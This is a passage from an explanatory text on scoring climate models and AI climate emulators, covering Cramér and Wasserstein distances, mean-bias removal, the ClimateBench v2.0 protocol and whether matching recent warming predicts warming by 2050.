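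Errors that cancel out can also reverse a ranking. Suppose daily maxima have a mean of 24°C on the coast and 30°C inland, with a standard deviation of 4°C in both places. One simulation is 2°C too warm everywhere. The other has a mean of 27°C in both places, so it misses the difference between them.

| Simulation | Average of the two separate distances (°C) | Distance after pooling (°C) |
|---|---|---|
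| 2°C too warm in both places | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| 27°C in both places | 0.62 | 0.04 |

The first simulation is more useful to a town on the coast, where its error is 2°C and the second's is 3°C. An insurer interested only in how often each temperature occurs across the whole region would prefer the second. Pooling over time can also hide errors, since a model whose winters are too warm and summers too cool can have a reasonable distribution over the year.

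All three distances settled with less data in Southeast Asia than in central North America, where the strong seasonal cycle produces a wide distribution with more than one peak. A sample of a few months there misses part of the range.

The rankings by all three distances depended mainly on how well a model simulated the mean. In the Mediterranean region, GFDL-ESM4 and IPSL-CM6A-LR had the means furthest from the reanalysis and ranked lowest by all three. MRI-ESM2-0 ranked fairly high there although it clearly overestimated the skewness. In several cases, the order of the models still depended on the measure or the scale. The Wasserstein distance was the most sensitive to the mean, and the Hellinger distance to outliers.

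### Removing a model's average error

If the mean dominates the distance, an evaluator can remove it and compare what remains. Singh and colleagues did this for two AI models, ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen, which they tested as climate simulators. The first gives a single forecast for the next day. The second adds random variation to that forecast, so it can generate many different plausible sequences of weather. Both learned from daily averages of ERA5 for 1979 to 2013, then simulated about 45 years, using each day's output as the input for the next. The researchers supplied the observed monthly sea surface temperature and sea ice, and the models generated the weather.

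Each Cramér distance was for one cell and one day of the year, so almost no data were pooled. With 50 simulated and ten observed values for 2015 to 2024, a single estimate for a perfect model has a standard deviation of about 0.05σ, which makes it little use for judging a model at any one place. The average over all cells and days is far more precise, and errors in different places or seasons cannot cancel.

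ArchesWeatherGen had the lowest distance of the configurations tested, except for 500 hPa height and sea-level pressure. Singh and colleagues suspect that the random component adds too much variability to these two fields, which vary smoothly from place to place. For humidity, the version without randomness clearly missed the upper tail, and ArchesWeatherGen came closest to ERA5.

The physical model MPI-ESM1.2-HR had much larger distances, partly because of its biases. The researchers therefore corrected its mean in each cell with ERA5 data from the evaluation period and recalculated the distances. The AI models still had an advantage, even though the correction favored the physical model by using the same data it was evaluated on. However, the available runs of the physical model ended in 2014, so direct comparison is limited to years in the AI models' training data.

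Whether to remove the mean bias before computing the distance depends on how the simulation will be used. A hydrologist who feeds raw temperatures into a snowmelt model needs the uncorrected distance, because the bias affects the model's results. Someone who always adjusts the mean before using a simulation needs the corrected distance, which measures the remaining differences in spread and shape.

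Treating 2015 to 2024 as one unchanging climate ignores any warming over the decade, but this has little effect on the Cramér distances. Suppose a place warmed steadily by 0.3°C over the ten years, and temperatures on a given date have a standard deviation of 4°C. The trend adds practically nothing to the observed spread. A simulation that started at the right temperature and missed the warming completely would be 0.15°C too cold on average, and its Cramér distance would be only about 0.002°C. On a tropical island with a standard deviation of 0.5°C, the distance would still be only about 0.013°C.

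The assumption is mostly harmless because the distance is barely sensitive to a trend, but for the same reason a good distance is little evidence that a model gets the trend right. Singh and colleagues report that their models did not capture all of the faster warming in the test period, yet ArchesWeatherGen had the best distance among their configurations.

### Scoring the years since 2015

ClimateBench v2.0, a protocol by Watson-Parris and colleagues, focuses on recent warming. The historical CMIP6 runs end in 2014, so the protocol reserves all later observations for testing, and modellers who use machine learning must not train on them. Candidate models must also pass physical checks, such as a balanced energy budget, before they are scored.

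The main score is the fair CRPS, calculated year by year. This makes dates matter again in evaluating free-running models, but for a different reason than in weather forecasting. A simulation's inputs for 2016 include that year's greenhouse gases but not whether there was an El Niño. Its ensemble for that year should therefore be centred on the right amount of warming and be wide enough to include the natural variation that occurred.

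Before scoring, the protocol converts each run and the observations to anomalies, which are differences from their own averages for 1985 to 2014. Suppose the observed global temperature rose from 14.0 to 14.5°C, while one model goes from 12.5 to 13.0°C and another from 14.0 to 15.0°C. In raw temperatures, the first model ends 1.5°C too cold and the second 0.5°C too warm. In anomalies, the first matches the observations and the second shows twice the observed warming. Watson-Parris and colleagues prefer anomalies because the benchmark concerns the change in regional temperature and rainfall by 2050, and they consider a biased model with an accurate response more useful for that purpose than an unbiased model with an inaccurate one.

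A second score keeps the bias and compares the simulated and observed global patterns of the recent climate, both relative to the observed average for 1985 to 2014. In the example results for CMIP6, NorESM2-LM from Norway led on the yearly anomalies, while its higher-resolution version, NorESM2-MM, and CESM2 from the United States led on the patterns.

The protocol reports each result as a skill score relative to the median CMIP6 model. The researchers decided against pooling all the models' runs as the reference, because the pool would include the models' disagreements as well as natural variability. It would therefore be too spread out, and almost any model centred on the observations would beat it.

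For global surface temperature, the 24 CMIP6 models scored between −2.6 and 0.7. CanESM5, UKESM1-0-LL and KACE-1-0-G warmed too fast. The worst model did worse than a forecast of no warming, which scored between about −1.5 and −1.8 on the surface temperature series. A very simple emulator, which multiplies a global temperature curve by a fixed map, scored 0.3 to 0.4, better than the median model. The models' scores for global rainfall differed only slightly. All the models underestimated the growth of the Earth's energy imbalance, the excess of absorbed over emitted energy, by about half.

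The scores in this example are based on only eight temperature values, one for each year from 2015 to 2022. Including the exceptionally warm years 2023 and 2024 would probably reduce the penalty on the fast-warming models. The simulations also leave out two events that altered the real climate in this period, the 2020 limit on sulphur in ships' fuel and the 2022 eruption of Hunga Tonga. The scores therefore count any effect of these events on temperature as model error.

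#### Why some results stay out of the ranking

The protocol prominently reports the average global warming since 2015 but does not rank models by it, because there is only one observed value. Suppose natural variability gives that value a standard deviation of 0.1°C, one model is correct, and a second model has the right spread but is 0.1°C too warm. The worse model then gets the better score 31% of the time. With ten independent observations, this would happen about 5% of the time.

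A single number can show that a model is clearly inconsistent with the observations. The protocol has a separate test for this, which divides the squared difference between the observation and the model's mean by the model's variance (or does the equivalent for several quantities together) and flags results that would be improbable if the observation were a draw from the model. The table shows why this statistic would make a bad score. In every row, the observed warming is 0.5°C and the model's mean is 0.9°C.

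| Standard deviation of the model (°C) | Test statistic | CRPS (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16 | 0.34 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.95 |

The statistic keeps falling as the spread grows, like the Dawid–Sebastiani divergence without its variance-ratio terms, whereas an absurd spread raises the CRPS sharply.

The test also needs many simulations. If it relied only on where the observation ranks among N members, the smallest possible two-sided p-value would be 2/(N + 1). With three members that is 0.5, and reaching 0.05 would take 39 members. Watson-Parris and colleagues therefore add segments from long runs without human influence, which show how much the model's climate varies on its own.

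For daily temperatures and rainfall, the protocol uses the histogram overlap that Perkins and colleagues introduced in 2007, rather than the CRPS or the Cramér distance. The overlap is improper, but that matters less here than in a short record, because each histogram pools many years of days over a region and season. The overlap is also familiar and easy to explain as the share of days that two histograms have in common. The protocol fixes the bin widths in advance so that no one can choose them to suit a particular model.

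It also first removes the warming trend by measuring each day against a moving average. Otherwise, two models whose distributions have the same shape could differ in overlap just because one warmed faster, and warming already has its own score.

The Cramér distance could compare the same simulated and observed data without bins, and it is guaranteed to be proper. Neither measure would be very sensitive to the tail. If 2% of real days are very hot and a simulation puts all of them in a cooler bin, the overlap drops to 0.98. A 5% error in the standard deviation of a normal distribution lowers it slightly more, to 0.976. The protocol therefore scores extremes separately, using quantities such as the hottest day of the year and the length of warm spells. Before calculating these, it averages every model and the observations onto a common grid of about one degree, because a finer grid would show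 higher peaks.

These daily results cover the whole historical period, which some AI models may have been trained on. The scorecard labels them accordingly and separates them from the results on held-out data.

#### One overall rank

Watson-Parris and colleagues do not combine the scores for different variables into an overall ranking of models. Doing so would require weighting, say, sea ice against rainfall, and any such weighting would be arbitrary.

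*GCMagicc v1* (2026), which presents a fast emulator of climate models, converts energy distances from ERA5 into percentiles within each diagnostic. This puts temperature and rainfall on one scale but discards the size of the differences. Three models with distances of 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12 get the same percentiles as three with distances of 0.1, 1 and 5. The colours in its charts therefore show which model is closer to ERA5 on a given diagnostic, but not whether the difference is large enough to matter.

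### Does a good match with the past predict the future?

People who plan for 2050 care about how well a model simulates the past mainly as a guide to how well it predicts the future. A model can match past warming and still be wrong about the future, because different mechanisms can produce the same past warming. Greenhouse gases warm the planet, while aerosols, fine particles that come mostly from burning fuel, cool it by reflecting sunlight. A model that responds strongly to changes in the planet's energy balance and has strong aerosol cooling can simulate the same twentieth-century warming as a model in which both are weak.

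In the following simplified calculation, warming is a sensitivity multiplied by the net extra energy in watts per square metre. In both models, greenhouse heating is 3.0 watts in 2014, 3.4 in 2025 and 4.5 in 2050. Aerosol cooling falls by a fifth between 2014 and 2025, and reaches half its 2014 value by 2050.

| Model | Sensitivity (°C per watt) | Aerosol cooling in 2014 (watts) | Warming by 2014 (°C) | Warming by 2025 (°C) | Warming by 2050 (°C) |
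|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak response | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Strong response | 0.8 | 1.75 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.9 |

The two models are indistinguishable in their global warming up to 2014, but they differ by 0.3°C by 2025 and by 0.9°C by 2050.

Watson-Parris and colleagues measured this effect with a simple climate model whose sensitivity and aerosol cooling were uncertain. They treated a simulation by NorESM2-LM as the real world and adjusted the simple model to match its global temperatures. With data up to 2014, the predicted warming for 2050 was still uncertain by almost 1°C. Adding data from 2015 to 2025 cut the variance of the prediction by about half, which narrows its range by roughly 30%, and moved its centre to the correct value. Nearly all the information came from the average temperature of the new decade relative to earlier ones. The trend within the decade helped little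 because natural variability dominates it.

This is good evidence that recent warming is informative about future warming, though only for the global mean and with a single simulation as the truth. It is not evidence that distances between daily distributions are informative too. The two invented models differ by 0.3°C in 2025. If daily temperatures at one place have a standard deviation of 4°C, this shift produces a Cramér distance of 0.006°C. If the global annual mean has a natural standard deviation of 0.1°C, the same shift produces a distance of 0.19°C. The Cramér distance is thus suitable for testing a model's warming only when applied to a quantity whose natural variability is small relative to the warming.

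Watson-Parris and colleagues treat even the link between the year-by-year scores and accuracy in 2050 as a working hypothesis. The earlier research they review is mixed. A 2010 study found that skill in simulating the present climate was only weakly related to the size of projected changes. A later study found that the CMIP6 models with the strongest recent warming agreed least with observations, which is a reason to trust their high projections less.

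*Guiding future global temperature distributions with simulations and observations* (2026) describes how to steer an emulator's output towards ERA5, and measures what fraction of the spread in late-century warming across CMIP6 models remains afterwards. If the fraction is high, the emulated versions of different models can all resemble the observed climate while their projections still differ almost as much as before. A good match obtained by steering is no reason to prefer one model's projection to another's.

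Singh and colleagues tested AI models that had low Cramér distances for 2015 to 2024 by running them again with the ocean surface 2 and 4°C warmer than in reality. They judged the response remarkably good for conditions so far outside the training data, but it still differed from the expected one, probably because the atmosphere in these models cannot affect the ocean and sea ice. Low distances for the recent climate therefore do not guarantee the expected response to warming in AI models either.

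ClimateBench v2.0 includes two more direct tests. In the first, a machine-learning model trains on the historical part of a physical model's simulation and then predicts that simulation's future, which the evaluator already knows. The three available physical models differ widely in equilibrium climate sensitivity, the long-run warming after a doubling of carbon dioxide: 5.2°C for CESM2, 3.6°C for MPI-ESM and 2.3°C for GISS ModelE2. A method that predicts all three simulations is unlikely to have succeeded by luck, although the physical models could all misrepresent the real climate in the same way.

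The second test uses climates of the distant past and applies to physical models as well. About 21,000 years ago, at the height of the last ice age, the world was 5 to 7°C colder and the air contained much less carbon dioxide. A model that responds too strongly to carbon dioxide simulates too cold a climate for that period. Sensitive and insensitive models differ far more for the ice age than for the decade since 2015, but the errors in the reference data are also far larger, because researchers have to infer the data from pollen, sediments and other indirect evidence.
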